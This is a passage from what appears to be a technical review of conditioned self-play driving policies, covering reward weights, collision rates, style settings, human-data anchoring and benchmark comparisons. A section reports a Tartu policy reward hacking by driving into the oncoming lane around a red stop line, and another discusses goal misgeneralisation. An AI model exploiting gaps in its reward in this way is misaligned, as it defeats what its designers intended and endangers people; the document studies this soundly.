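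| Drivers with a weight below 0.1 | Share of pairs | Share of collisions | Collision rate, relative to pairs with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1% | 8% | 12.7 |
| Exactly one | 18% | 41% | 3.6 |
| Neither | 81% | 51% | 1 |

Taken together, pairs with at least one low-weight driver collide about four times as often as the rest:

$$\frac{0.49 / 0.19}{0.51 / 0.81} \approx 4.1$$

If the 49% covers only pairs with exactly one such driver, those pairs collide about five times as often as pairs with none. Either way, the collision weight has a large effect in the intended direction.

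These counts come from training, not from a controlled sweep that changes one weight and repeats the same scenes. Still, the simulator draws each weight at random, as a controlled experiment would, so low-weight drivers do not start in harder places or in larger vehicles than other drivers. But the counts average over all the other weights, and they don't show whether the effect holds at any particular setting or in any particular kind of scene.

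The rule for ending a run could also inflate the contrast. A collision ends a vehicle's run only if its collision weight is at least 0.5, and leaving the road ends it only if its off-road weight is at least 0.5. Drivers with lower weights carry on after a crash, so they spend more time on the road and can hit something again. This seems to matter little for moderate weights, because the off-road counts are flat from 0.25 upwards, even across the 0.5 threshold. It could matter more near zero, because a driver that is barely penalised for a crash has little reason to move away from the vehicle it has just hit.

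### Why one driver's setting cannot fix the collision rate

A driver can choose its own position in the lane, but a collision takes two vehicles, and often either of them could have prevented it. Suppose a conflict turns into a crash only if both drivers fail to avoid it, and they fail independently. The chance of a crash between drivers $i$ and $j$ is then proportional to a product:

$$P_{ij} \propto f(w_i)\, f(w_j)$$

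Here $f(w)$ is the chance that a driver with collision weight $w$ fails to avoid the crash. In the table above, this chance is 3.6 times higher for low-weight drivers. Under the formula, two low-weight drivers should therefore collide about 13 times as often as two other drivers, and the ratio from the counts is 12.7. One match is weak support for the formula, especially as repeated crashes may inflate the counts, but it shows how the two settings could combine.

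With the ratios from the table, the same driver has very different collision rates in different traffic:

| | No low-weight drivers around it | One in ten | All low-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with a weight of 0.1 or more | 1 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Driver with a weight below 0.1 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 12.7 |

A driver's collision rate alone is not enough to tell whether that driver is careful. A careful driver surrounded by careless ones collides as often as a careless driver surrounded by careful ones, because in both cases each encounter is between a careful driver and a careless one.

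A higher collision weight still helps in every column. It makes a driver more willing to wait and leave room, but it can't make other drivers brake, and a car stopped in a queue can do little to avoid being hit from behind. The driver also cannot fully adjust to the drivers around it, because Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give each vehicle only its own weights, as do most later systems.

Even the rate of at-fault collisions depends on the surrounding traffic. In BehaviorBench, the same unconditioned policy caused far more collisions among replayed cars than among copies of itself. A developer who promises a collision rate for a setting therefore has to specify the traffic. Measures that depend mostly on the car itself, such as its speed or how hard it brakes, are better for checking whether a weight works at all.

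### Aggressive, normal and cautious styles in BehaviorBench

Distelzweig and colleagues tested whether their three named styles differ as intended. A single conditioned policy drove the ego vehicle through the 1,000 interactive scenes in each style, among rule-driven cars. The policy's conditioning vector contains seven reward weights, a preferred lane offset, a speed limit and a minimum time to collision with the car ahead. Each time step above the speed limit or below the minimum time to collision incurs a fixed penalty of 0.1.

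Collisions were most frequent under the aggressive setting, as intended. They were equally rare under the normal and cautious settings, which is not very surprising because both have the same collision weight. The cautious setting differs from the normal one in other parameters, including a lower speed limit and a longer minimum time to collision.

The normal setting had by far the fewest comfort violations, and the cautious setting had markedly more, so comfort did not decline steadily from cautious to aggressive. Distelzweig and colleagues explain that the cautious car slows down often because of its low speed limit and keeps adjusting its speed to maintain a wide gap. The aggressive setting also had many violations, but those came from lane changes and overtaking.

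The "cautious" style gives a rougher ride than "normal", though a passenger might well expect a smoother one. Each style changes several numbers at once, so this comparison can't show which of them is responsible. To find out, Distelzweig and colleagues changed one number of the normal setting at a time and drove the same scenes again.

| Change to the normal setting | Effect on the intended measure | Main side effect |
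|---|---|---|
| Speed limit halved, from 20 to 10 | Mean speed falls by 2.23 m/s | 4.21 more comfort violations per drive |
| Collision weight cut from 3 to 0.3 | At-fault collisions rise from 3.7% to 4.9% | Small |
| Comfort weight cut from 0.015 to 0 | Comfort violations rise from 0.62 to 5.12 per drive | Mean speed rises by 0.84 m/s |
| Lane-alignment weight cut from 0.013 to 0.00025 | None | Small |
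| Lane-centring weight cut from 0.02 to 0 | Distance from the lane centre grows by 4.7 cm | Small |
| Minimum time to collision cut from 3 to 0 | At-fault collisions rise by 1.1 percentage points | Mean speed rises by 0.74 m/s |

The speed-limit row supports their explanation for the cautious style. Halving the limit adds almost as many comfort violations as removing the comfort weight and leaves the at-fault collision rate almost unchanged, at 3.6%.

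Cutting the lane-alignment weight by a factor of 50 does not change how well the car aligns with its lane, presumably because the other reward terms already keep it parallel. The lane-centring weight does have an effect, but removing it moves the car by less than 5 cm on average. The preferred offset in Tartu moves cars by up to 30 cm, so specifying the desired position seems to give better control than weighting the distance from it.

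Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the reward weights give largely independent control over different aspects of driving. The evidence supports this for speed, comfort and lane position, but is weaker for collisions. Cutting the collision weight tenfold raised the collision rate from 3.7% to 4.9%, or 12 more collisions in 1,000 drives, with one drive per scene. If the two sets of drives were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about nine collisions. Using the same scenes for both sets should reduce the error somewhat, but the increase is still not much larger than the noise.

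This small effect is consistent with the large one in Tartu. The Tartu counts change most for weights below a tenth of the maximum, and 0.3 is exactly a tenth of 3. The BehaviorBench policy also has other incentives to avoid a crash when its collision weight falls, including the penalty for closing in on the car ahead. The cars around it are rule-driven and brake for a car in front of them.

The test compares only two values of each number, so it cannot show whether behaviour changes gradually between them. It also starts from the normal setting every time, so it could miss a weight that has an effect only at other settings.

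### Unexpected behaviour and realism

Individual drives can go wrong even when the average behaviour looks right. Distelzweig and colleagues show scenes in which the aggressive cars behave as intended, for example by overtaking a vehicle that the recorded driver stayed behind. They also show an aggressive car in the wrong lane and a normal one that fails to complete a left turn. Some cautious cars fail similarly.

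Some of these failures may be the best behaviour for an odd combination of weights. For example, a driver with a low penalty for driving against traffic has reason to use the wrong lane. No setting rewards a failed left turn, so that probably reflects a gap in what the policy has learned. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that traffic cars don't have to drive perfectly, since a good planner should cope with imperfect drivers. This is reasonable for test traffic, but a developer who wants to put the same policy in a car needs to know which failures come from the setting and which from the network.

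They also compared each style with human driving, using the 2024 rules of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, under which scores are not comparable with Gigaflow's 0.62. Here, the policy under test controlled all the vehicles in a scene. The kinematic score covers speed and acceleration, and the interaction score covers collisions, time to collision and distance to other objects. These are the results for the interactive scenes:

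| Who drives | Overall realism | Kinematic score | Interaction score | Average distance from the recorded position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drivers | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0 m |
| SMART | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 3.7 m |
| Normal setting | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 6.0 m |
| Aggressive setting | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 5.4 m |
| Cautious setting | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 14.1 m |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 7.4 m |
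| Unconditioned self-play policy | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 6.5 m |

All three settings beat the unconditioned policy, and Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to the richer reward. The settings have nearly the same overall score but differ on its components. The aggressive setting has the most human-like speed and acceleration, because its higher target speed is closer to the average in the recordings. The cautious setting matches the normal one on interactions, but its cars end up 14.1 m from where the human drivers were, more than twice as far as on the other two settings. A car can score well on collisions and time to collision by hanging back, even if it doesn't drive much like a person.

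### Asking for an outcome instead of setting a weight

An earlier way to steer simulated drivers was to specify a particular result. *CtRL-Sim* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2024) trained a Transformer on Waymo recordings replayed in a physics simulator. At each step, the model predicts how much reward the vehicle will still collect for reaching its goal, avoiding other vehicles and staying on the road. It then chooses an action that fits those predictions.

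To steer a vehicle, the user shifts the predicted return $G$ for one of the three rewards before the model picks an action:

$$p'(G \mid s) \propto p(G \mid s)\, e^{\kappa G}$$

With $\kappa = 0$, the model imitates the recordings. Positive values make it favour high returns, and negative values make it favour low ones. Suppose the model assigns a 90% chance to a return of 0 (no crash) and a 10% chance to a return of −1 (a crash). It then samples the crash return 1.5% of the time with $\kappa = 2$ and 45% of the time with $\kappa = -2$.

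Rowe and colleagues varied $\kappa$ from −25 to 25 for one vehicle in each of 1,000 scenes, while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. Rates of collisions, off-road driving and reaching the goal all changed fairly steadily in the intended direction. After half an hour of fine-tuning on 3,500 simulated collision scenes, the model produced 2.1 times as many collisions at $\kappa = -25$ as before.

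A sampled crash return does not guarantee a crash, because the other driver has a say as well. In a second test, the steered vehicle met a planner that could react to it. The share of scenes in which the two collided was:

| Model | $\kappa = -10$ | $\kappa = 10$ | $\kappa = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0% | 8.7% | Not reported |
| Fine-tuned on collisions | 33.8% | 18.5% | 12.8% |

Steering barely changed how often the original model collided with the planner, because the model had learned from mostly ordinary driving and had few crashes to imitate. Fine-tuning gave the user a much wider range of collision rates, but even at its most careful setting, the fine-tuned model collided with the planner more often than the original did when steered towards crashing. It also drove less like the recorded drivers at every value of $\kappa$. New training data can therefore make a setting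 more effective while also changing the behaviour that each value produces.

Rowe and colleagues give the driver a target return, which it may be unable to achieve. Reward weights avoid this difficulty because they set only what the driver tries to achieve, and the result depends on the traffic. However, Rowe and colleagues did not need self-play training, and their drivers stay closer to human behaviour because they imitate it.

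### Why some behaviour is easier to steer

Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, offer an explanation for why some settings work better than others. Their model also imitates Waymo recordings. It describes each driver with four numbers, for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration, which it infers from that driver's recorded returns and which a user can later set. How much a return reveals about the driver depends on the ratio

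$$\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the variation in preferences between drivers and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ is the variation in returns from other causes. Speed produces a signal at every step, so there is little noise. If the noise is a quarter of $\sigma_0^2$, the ratio is 0.8. Collisions are rare and depend on the situation. If the noise is nine times $\sigma_0^2$, the ratio is only 0.1, and the model learns little about what a careful driver does differently.

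The results largely fit this account. Speed and acceleration responded steadily to their settings. Safety responded strongly only after Lu and colleagues changed how they labelled the training data. At first they gave a safety label only to vehicles already close to a hazard, but later they gave every vehicle a label that fades smoothly with distance from danger. The setting for staying on the road worked under one way of measuring the return but not under others.

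A self-play policy receives its weights directly rather than inferring them, so the formula does not apply as it stands. But rare events still give the policy few chances to learn what a weight does, and the pattern is similar. The preferred lane offset in Tartu affects the reward at nearly every step and works almost perfectly, while the off-road weight affects the reward only occasionally and works over a quarter of its range.

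Lu and colleagues also correct for the scene by subtracting its typical return. A car on a highway rarely leaves the road whatever its driver is like, so a raw count would make every highway driver look careful. The Tartu counts do not need this correction because the weights there are random, but any comparison of drivers in different places does need it.

Their most useful warning is that stalling can pass for successful steering of the policy if only safety is measured. A car that stops in the road seldom hits anything, so its safety return rises. Lu and colleagues therefore measure how each of the four settings affects all four returns, and separately check that the driving remains physically plausible. BehaviorBench's cautious cars show why this is necessary, because they score well on interaction but hold up traffic.

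### Steering camera-based policies

Recent work on camera-based driving tests similar properties in systems that set the style by means other than reward weights. In *PersonaDrive* (2026), the simplest baseline gives a driving model called SimLingo the name of the style as a text instruction. SimLingo drove only 6.2% faster with the aggressive instruction than with the conservative one, and its acceleration showed no clear order across the styles. Its driving score changed by less than 1%.

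A model that ignores the style instruction would get a steady driving score across styles, so a steady score is better evidence that style does not harm the driving when the behaviour also changes. *PersonaDrive* proposes a method that looks up examples of human driving in a separate database for each style. Its driving scores stay within 2.4% of one another, but its behaviour did change with the instruction, and comfort fell by 15.7% as the driving became faster and less smooth.

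*Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports finer control, using a single coefficient $\alpha$ to move a base model towards a teacher model with a distinct style. With an assertive teacher, measured assertiveness rose at every step as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. The driving score stayed high and peaked near $\alpha = 0.75$, so raising $\alpha$ further made the driving more assertive but slightly worse.

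The same work tests whether blending two styles changes behaviour by the weighted sum of their separate effects. Reward weights need not combine this way. At the red light in the earlier example, the best behaviour switches at a single value of the stop-line weight, so a setting halfway between two others can produce the same driving as one of them. *CounterPlay* uses settings midway between cautious and normal and between normal and aggressive. A developer who wanted to offer these midway settings as driving styles would have to measure how each one drives.

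## Unsafe and unintended behaviour in conditioned policies

A conditioned policy may run a red light because its setting rewards doing so, because it exploits a gap in the reward, because it responds wrongly to an unfamiliar situation, or because it learned behaviour that works only among copies of itself. These causes look the same to an observer, but each requires a fix in a different part of the system.

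| Cause | Example | Where a fix has to start |
|---|---|---|
| The setting is unsafe by design | A driver with a stop-line weight near zero runs a light | The conditioning vector |
| The reward terms miss what the designer meant | A car swerves round a red stop line | The reward terms |
| The policy misreads its goal or gets an unfamiliar setting | A car leaves its route at a junction | The variety of training |
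| Conventions among copies differ from people's | A car pulls out in front of traffic that has priority | The other drivers in training, or human data |

### Settings that are unsafe by design

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues deliberately included drivers that run red lights or travel the wrong way in Gigaflow's traffic. One network controls all the drivers, so the network that drives almost without incident on a safety-first setting can also drive recklessly.

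A software fault could therefore make a careful car reckless. If the conditioning vector holds raw reward weights and a bug fills it with zeros, the network drives as if there were no penalty for running a red light. With *TerraZero*'s scaling from −1 to 1, zeros would instead give an average driver, but a flipped sign would turn the most careful setting into the least careful. The network cannot reject such a vector, because its training included drivers like these.

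*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* stops a vehicle immediately after it collides, leaves the road or runs a red light. Like the halting rule in *Pictura*, this makes a wrong input less likely to produce reckless driving. The drawback is that traffic is less varied, because a vehicle that breaks a rule becomes a stationary obstacle instead of a moving hazard.

### A gap in the red-light penalty

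The clearest case of reward hacking comes from the Tartu policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. For the CARLA tests, Sisask and colleagues set every penalty weight to the top of its training range, giving the policy the strongest incentive to obey that its reward could provide. They then reviewed 110 red-light violations by their Transformer policy.

About 84% of these violations occurred because training and CARLA define running a red light differently. In training, the penalty applies when any part of the car touches a red stop line. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

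The other 16%, about 18 cases, were reward hacking. The stop line covers only the lane that leads into the junction. The car moved into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and crossed the junction on red without a penalty.

A higher stop-line weight cannot prevent this detour. The weight multiplies an indicator that is zero unless the car touches the line, so the detour earns the same reward whether the weight is 0.1 or 100. Raising the weight only increases the penalty for crossing the line, which makes the detour relatively better.

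Other reward terms do make the detour costly. At the top of its range, the lane-alignment penalty is about 0.025 for each 0.1-second step against the direction of the lane, or 0.25 per second. This assumes that the simulator compares the car's heading with the lane it is in. For a car with future rewards worth 1, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Loss |
|---|---|
| Cross the red line | 1 |
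| Spend one second in the oncoming lane | 0.25 |
| Wait five seconds, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step | 0.39 |
| Wait five seconds, with a discount factor of 0.999 per step | 0.05 |

An impatient policy should take the detour, and a patient one should wait. A larger lane-alignment penalty would also discourage the detour, but it would make the car less likely to pass a parked lorry. Sisask and colleagues propose a more direct fix, adding a penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red.

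The simulator's physics can have gaps too. In the team's early experiments, cars took sharp curves at speeds that no real car could hold. The team then added a friction limit, so a car that enters a bend too fast now runs wide. With a friction coefficient of 1, the maximum speed on a curve with a 20 m radius is about 50 km/h.

### Rules with no reward behind them

The Tartu reward has no penalty for passing a stop sign without stopping, whereas CARLA requires a full stop every time. Tartu's map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line, and because yield signs are much more common there, Sisask and colleagues want the car to stop only when it has to give way.

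The team watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62%, the car had nobody to give way to at the junction. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, about 16 cases, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. Most of the violations are therefore consistent with the yield rule the team had in mind, and only the last group is clearly unsafe under either a stop rule or a yield rule.

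A further test shows that the policy has not learned the yield rule either. The team built 63 scenarios in Tartu in which a vehicle on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line would collide if both kept their speed. No collisions occurred, but the vehicle on the side road gave way in only 41% of the scenarios, while the vehicle with priority gave way in the other 59%.

Repeating the test with the stop lines hidden changed the outcome in one of 63 scenarios. The policy evidently uses something else to determine which vehicle goes first, perhaps the vehicles' positions and speeds. The stop line has no effect on the reward, so the reward doesn't train the policy to use it.

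The policy is similarly inconsistent around pedestrians. It stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios with a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk. When the pedestrian walked across on a fixed path, it stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of cases, drove across behind the pedestrian in 71%, and drove across in front in 15%. The reported yielding rate of 85% combines the first two outcomes, although passing close behind someone is a much weaker form of yielding than stopping. The policy's observations do not label pedestrians, so it can only recognise them by features such as size and speed.

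The policy follows rules that help it reach its goal. In 128 scenarios where a car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it turned from the wrong lane only once. But it changed lanes only one to three seconds before left turns, which would be late for a human driver.

### Why Gigaflow breaks these rules so rarely

Gigaflow's policy has far lower violation rates on the same CARLA benchmarks, according to the comparison by Sisask and colleagues:

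| CARLA benchmark | Red lights, Tartu | Red lights, Gigaflow | Stop signs, Tartu | Stop signs, Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard test routes | 2.20 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| LAV | 3.66 | 0.00 | 2.13 | 0.00 |
| Longest6 | 2.82 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.03 |

The mismatch in definitions does not explain the whole gap. If 16% of the violations on the Leaderboard routes were reward hacking, the rate of reward-hacking violations alone would be about 0.35, or 35 times Gigaflow's total.

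Sisask and colleagues find this surprising because they believe Gigaflow models red lights in much the same way. One possible explanation is that Gigaflow's drivers lose little by waiting. With its discounting, a ten-second wait reduces the value of a goal worth 1 by only 0.03, while a second in the oncoming lane at 10 m/s can bring a penalty of up to 0.275. The same gap could therefore exist in Gigaflow's reward without being worth exploiting. Gigaflow also trained on variants of CARLA's own maps, which may have made the test junctions more familiar. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

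The stop-sign figures are harder to interpret because the Gigaflow paper by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues is unclear about whether its reward penalises running stop signs. The main text lists penalties for running red lights or stop signs, but the detailed definition in the appendix mentions only red lights. *Argus* penalises running stop signs in the same way as running red lights, and lists this as a change from Gigaflow.

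If Gigaflow has no stop-sign penalty, something else must explain its near-perfect record. For example, the code that converts CARLA's world into Gigaflow's observations might represent a stop sign as a red light until the car has stopped. Until the cause is known, the record is poor evidence that stopping at signs emerges from self-play alone.

### Better reward terms, or more scale

These failures fit a wider pattern of flawed reward design. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight simple sanity checks for reward functions. They applied the checks to earlier work on reinforcement learning for driving and found flaws in almost all of it.

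One way to check a reward function is to compare its crash penalty with the reward for reaching goals. With Gigaflow's highest collision weight, the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is 4, equal to the reward for reaching four goals. No passenger would accept that trade. The flaw rarely matters, because a competent driver can usually reach its goal without crashing, but it affects the driver's decision when safety and progress conflict.

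Reward design is harder still because good driving depends on the region, the weather and the type of road (*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). For example, the same line means "stop" in CARLA and "yield" in Tartu. Benchmarks also differ in how they treat red lights. In CARLA, the penalty for running one is nearly as large as the penalty for hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan's score does not include red-light violations.

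Better reward terms should work for red lights, since a simulator can easily check whether a car is inside a junction on red. A reward term for yielding is harder to write. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a vehicle gave way at a line. A car that slows down may be yielding or taking the corner carefully.

Scale would probably help with clumsy driving, as it did with merging in Gigaflow, whose network is larger than the Tartu Transformer and was trained on over 150 times as much driving. But more training makes a policy better at collecting the reward as written, including by exploiting gaps in it, and cannot add a term that the designer left out.

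The Tartu team's other network, Deep Sets, trained on 11 times as much driving as the Transformer and ran fewer red lights, with a rate of 1.18 on the Leaderboard routes. These results do not settle whether the extra training explains the difference, because Deep Sets also has a different architecture and completed only 56% of the route on average, compared with the Transformer's 84%.

### Leaving the route

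The Tartu policies left their route in 45% of CARLA scenarios and got stuck in 17%. In one recording, a car began to turn right towards its waypoint, found stopped vehicles in the way, and went back to the main road.

That behaviour has at least three possible explanations. The car may have taken a sensible detour to the same waypoint, which CARLA still counts as a deviation. It may have been unable to handle the blocked turn. Or training may have taught it to pursue something other than the waypoint, such as staying on whichever road is clear.

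The last possibility is goal misgeneralisation, which *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) distinguishes from a failure of capability. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it acts competently in a new environment but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. In one example from the paper, an agent learned a platform game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still played skilfully, but getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward throughout training.

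The distinction affects the remedy because greater competence can make goal misgeneralisation worse, according to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). A better understanding of traffic would help a car that gets stuck halfway through a turn, but it would only help a car that is heading for the wrong road to reach that road more reliably.

Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training helps if it separates the intended goal from its substitutes. But randomisation alone may not be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines training that maximises average return over random environments, which is also Gigaflow's approach. Suppose the intended goal and a substitute call for different actions in only one episode in 1,000. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the substitute loses at most 0.001 on average,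 so the training signal to correct it is weak.

The paper's alternative is to minimise the worst expected regret, where regret is the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's actual return. This gives much more weight to rare environments in which the policy does badly. In grid worlds, training on random environments still produced goal misgeneralisation. Regret-based methods were more robust, but they did not always find the policy that minimises the worst expected regret.

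These demonstrations are in games and grid worlds, and the driving results are only suggestive. The strongest candidate for goal misgeneralisation in driving is the earlier test in which Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues moved goals behind the vehicles. To establish it, a study would have to show that the failing cars consistently and competently pursue some other goal. Without that evidence, a lack of practice at reversing explains the missed goals just as well.

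### Unfamiliar settings and vehicles

A setting can be unfamiliar to a policy even if each weight is within its training range. The Tartu tests, which set all penalty weights to their maximum, are an example. Training draws the weights independently, so the chance that all six land in the top tenth of their ranges is about one in three million. If the Transformer's 57 years of driving consist of episodes averaging 30 seconds, it trained on about 60 million vehicle episodes, and only around 18 of them had all six weights that high.

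The setting meant to be safest was therefore also one of the least practised. This does not prove that the choice harmed the results, because a network can generalise from similar settings. The setting could partly explain some of the failures in CARLA, such as cars that stop halfway through a tight turn, although Sisask and colleagues suspect the unfamiliar maps.

The best evidence on weights outside the training range is still Dosovitskiy and Koltun's Doom experiment, in which the version trained only on positive weights failed when it needed a negative one. Driving studies have tested other unfamiliar conditions, with mixed results. Gigaflow's policy coped with longer red lights than it had trained on. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran the same policy at 15 actions per second in its long safety test, compared with about three in training.

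The Tartu policies were more fragile. They steered too much or too little, and made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the team randomised how strongly each vehicle responds to steering and acceleration. A policy that copes with one kind of unfamiliar input may therefore fail on another, so success with long red lights is little evidence that a policy can handle a collision weight of twice the maximum.

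### Conventions that people do not share

In the 63 junction scenarios, the two copies never collided, even though they mostly reversed the priority rule and let the car on the side road go first. But a human driver on the main road would expect to go first and might not brake for a car pulling out of the side road.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) try to prevent such habits without writing a reward term for each rule. Their reward consists only of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They use human driving data, in two stages, to guide the behaviour that this reward doesn't specify.

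1. A network learns to imitate a small set of recorded human drives. This network, called the anchor, then stays fixed.
2. A new policy trains by self-play, with an extra penalty when its action probabilities differ from the anchor's in the same situation.

The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\right)\right]$$

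where $\tau$ is the anchor and $\lambda$, here 0.075, sets the strength of the pull. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they are identical.

The policy trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The team then tested it in 10,000 unseen Waymo scenes, where the other road users followed their recorded paths.

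| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Off-road | Goal reached without a collision or leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Using half an hour of human driving data reduced at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the car left the road more than twice as often, so the share of clean drives hardly changed. The benefit was clearer in the severity of crashes. The share of collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, a level at which the risk of serious injury rises sharply, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

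Anchoring also slowed the cars down, bringing them much closer to the human drivers' pace. Drives took an average of 38 steps of 0.1 seconds without anchoring and 64 with it. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the unanchored cars' faster driving to discounting. They also report that the anchored cars keep larger gaps, cut in less and yield more at junctions.

The anchor itself, trained on 30 minutes of data, drives cleanly to its goal in only 37.1% of tests of the same kind. The policy therefore learns to drive competently through self-play, and the human data mainly influences which of many workable driving styles it adopts.

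The 30 minutes include only the drives that the anchor imitates, while the self-play training also uses starting positions, road maps and goals from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. When training used only ten scenes, the at-fault collision rate was 14% even with the anchor. The test uses log replay, so it shows whether the policy fits in with recorded behaviour, but not how people would respond to it.

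The gain is smaller when the traffic reacts. In the 200 most interactive scenes, 30 minutes of data cut the at-fault collision rate from 4.9% to 2.6% with replayed road users, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% with rule-driven cars. With three hours of data, the rate with rule-driven cars was 3.6%, hardly different from the rate with no data. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points.

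Human data might also fix the Tartu failures, as Sisask and colleagues suggest for yielding. Cornelisse and colleagues' experiment does not test this, because their policy observes lanes, road edges and other road users but no traffic lights or signs. Neither the anchor nor the policy could therefore learn to respond to lights or signs.

### SPACeR, and what anchoring costs in diversity

*SPACeR* uses a much stronger anchor, a model that was trained on the full set of Waymo training scenes and observes the entire scene. The self-play policy is far smaller, with about 65,000 parameters, and observes only its own surroundings. The method supplements the ordinary reward with a bonus for each action to which the anchor assigns high probability, and a KL penalty when the policy's action probabilities differ from the anchor's.

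On the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, realism rose from 0.710 for plain self-play to 0.741, while the anchor model scored 0.766. In the best of several simulations, the average distance from the recorded positions fell from 12.7 m to 4.1 m. The paper points out a known flaw in this score. When a recorded driver turned into a car park and the simulated one safely drove on, that legal choice counted as unrealistic.

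A bonus for likely actions reduces variety, while the KL penalty preserves it. Suppose that human drivers at a certain gap wait 60% of the time and go 40% of the time. The bonus is largest, on average, if the policy always waits, so it removes the minority behaviour. The KL penalty is zero only if the policy keeps the 60–40 split. In the experiments, the bonus alone made the policy's choices less varied and lowered realism in one comparison from 0.70 to 0.69, while the KL penalty preserved variety and raised realism to 0.73.

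Preserving variety in this sense does not preserve distinct driving styles, because a single policy can wait or go as often as human drivers do without responding to any setting. In a conditioned policy, an anchor that does not receive the reward weights pulls behaviour at every setting towards that of the same average driver.

A one-step example shows how strong this effect can be. With *SPACeR*'s form of the penalty, the best probabilities for a setting $w$ are

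$$\pi(a \mid w) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{A_w(a)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the anchor, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $A_w(a)$ is the value of action $a$ under that setting. Suppose that human drivers take a certain gap 10% of the time. Going is worth 0.5 more than waiting to an aggressive driver, and 0.5 less to a cautious one.

| Strength of the anchor | Aggressive setting goes | Cautious setting goes |
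|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 94% | 0.1% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 15% | 6% |

With the stronger anchor, both drivers are close to the human average and the setting loses most of its effect. This may be desirable in a car on the road, because it also weakens the reckless settings. It is a drawback in training traffic, because an anchor to ordinary driving suppresses the rare wrong-way driver.

Neither study measures this drawback. Cornelisse and colleagues built a network that can take its reward weights and the anchor's strength as inputs, but they kept them all fixed. They suggest making their policies more robust by adding drivers that cannot see some of the others, as Gigaflow does. Applied Intuition, the company behind *SPACeR*, proposes varying the anchor's strength to create harder traffic, such as aggressive cut-ins, and names controllability as future work. An anchor that also takes a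 driving style as an input might avoid the conflict, but it would need human recordings labelled with each driver's style.

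## Choosing the driving style for use on the road

Training a conditioned policy produces a range of driving styles, and the designer has to choose which one a car will use. With an ordinary policy, the designer makes this choice before training by fixing the reward weights, and changing it means retraining, which would take up to ten days at Gigaflow's scale. With a conditioned policy, the designer can compare settings without retraining, but still has to decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk.

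### Three published settings

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list the safety-first values they used in their long self-play test. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* gives the values the Tartu team used in its benchmark tests. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* gives a "careful-driver" setting for policies trained in its simulator, Gigapixel. The table shows each value with its training range in brackets.

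| | Gigaflow | Tartu | Gigapixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision weight | 3 (0–3) | 1 (0–1) | 3 (0–3) |
| Off-road weight | 3 (0–3) | 1 (0–1) | 3 (0–3) |
| Red-light weight | 1 (0–1) | 1 (0–1) | 1 (0–1) |
| Comfort weight | 0.05 (0–0.1) | 0.01 (0–0.01) | 0.05 (0–0.05) |
| Reversing weight | 0.005 (0.00025–0.0075) | None | 0.005 (0.00025–0.0075) |
| Speeding weight | None | None | 0 (0–1) |
| Goal radius | 10 m (2–12 m) | 3 m (1–3 m) | 5 m (2–12 m) |

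All three settings use the maximum collision, off-road and red-light weights. They differ in the comfort weight, which Gigaflow sets to half its maximum.

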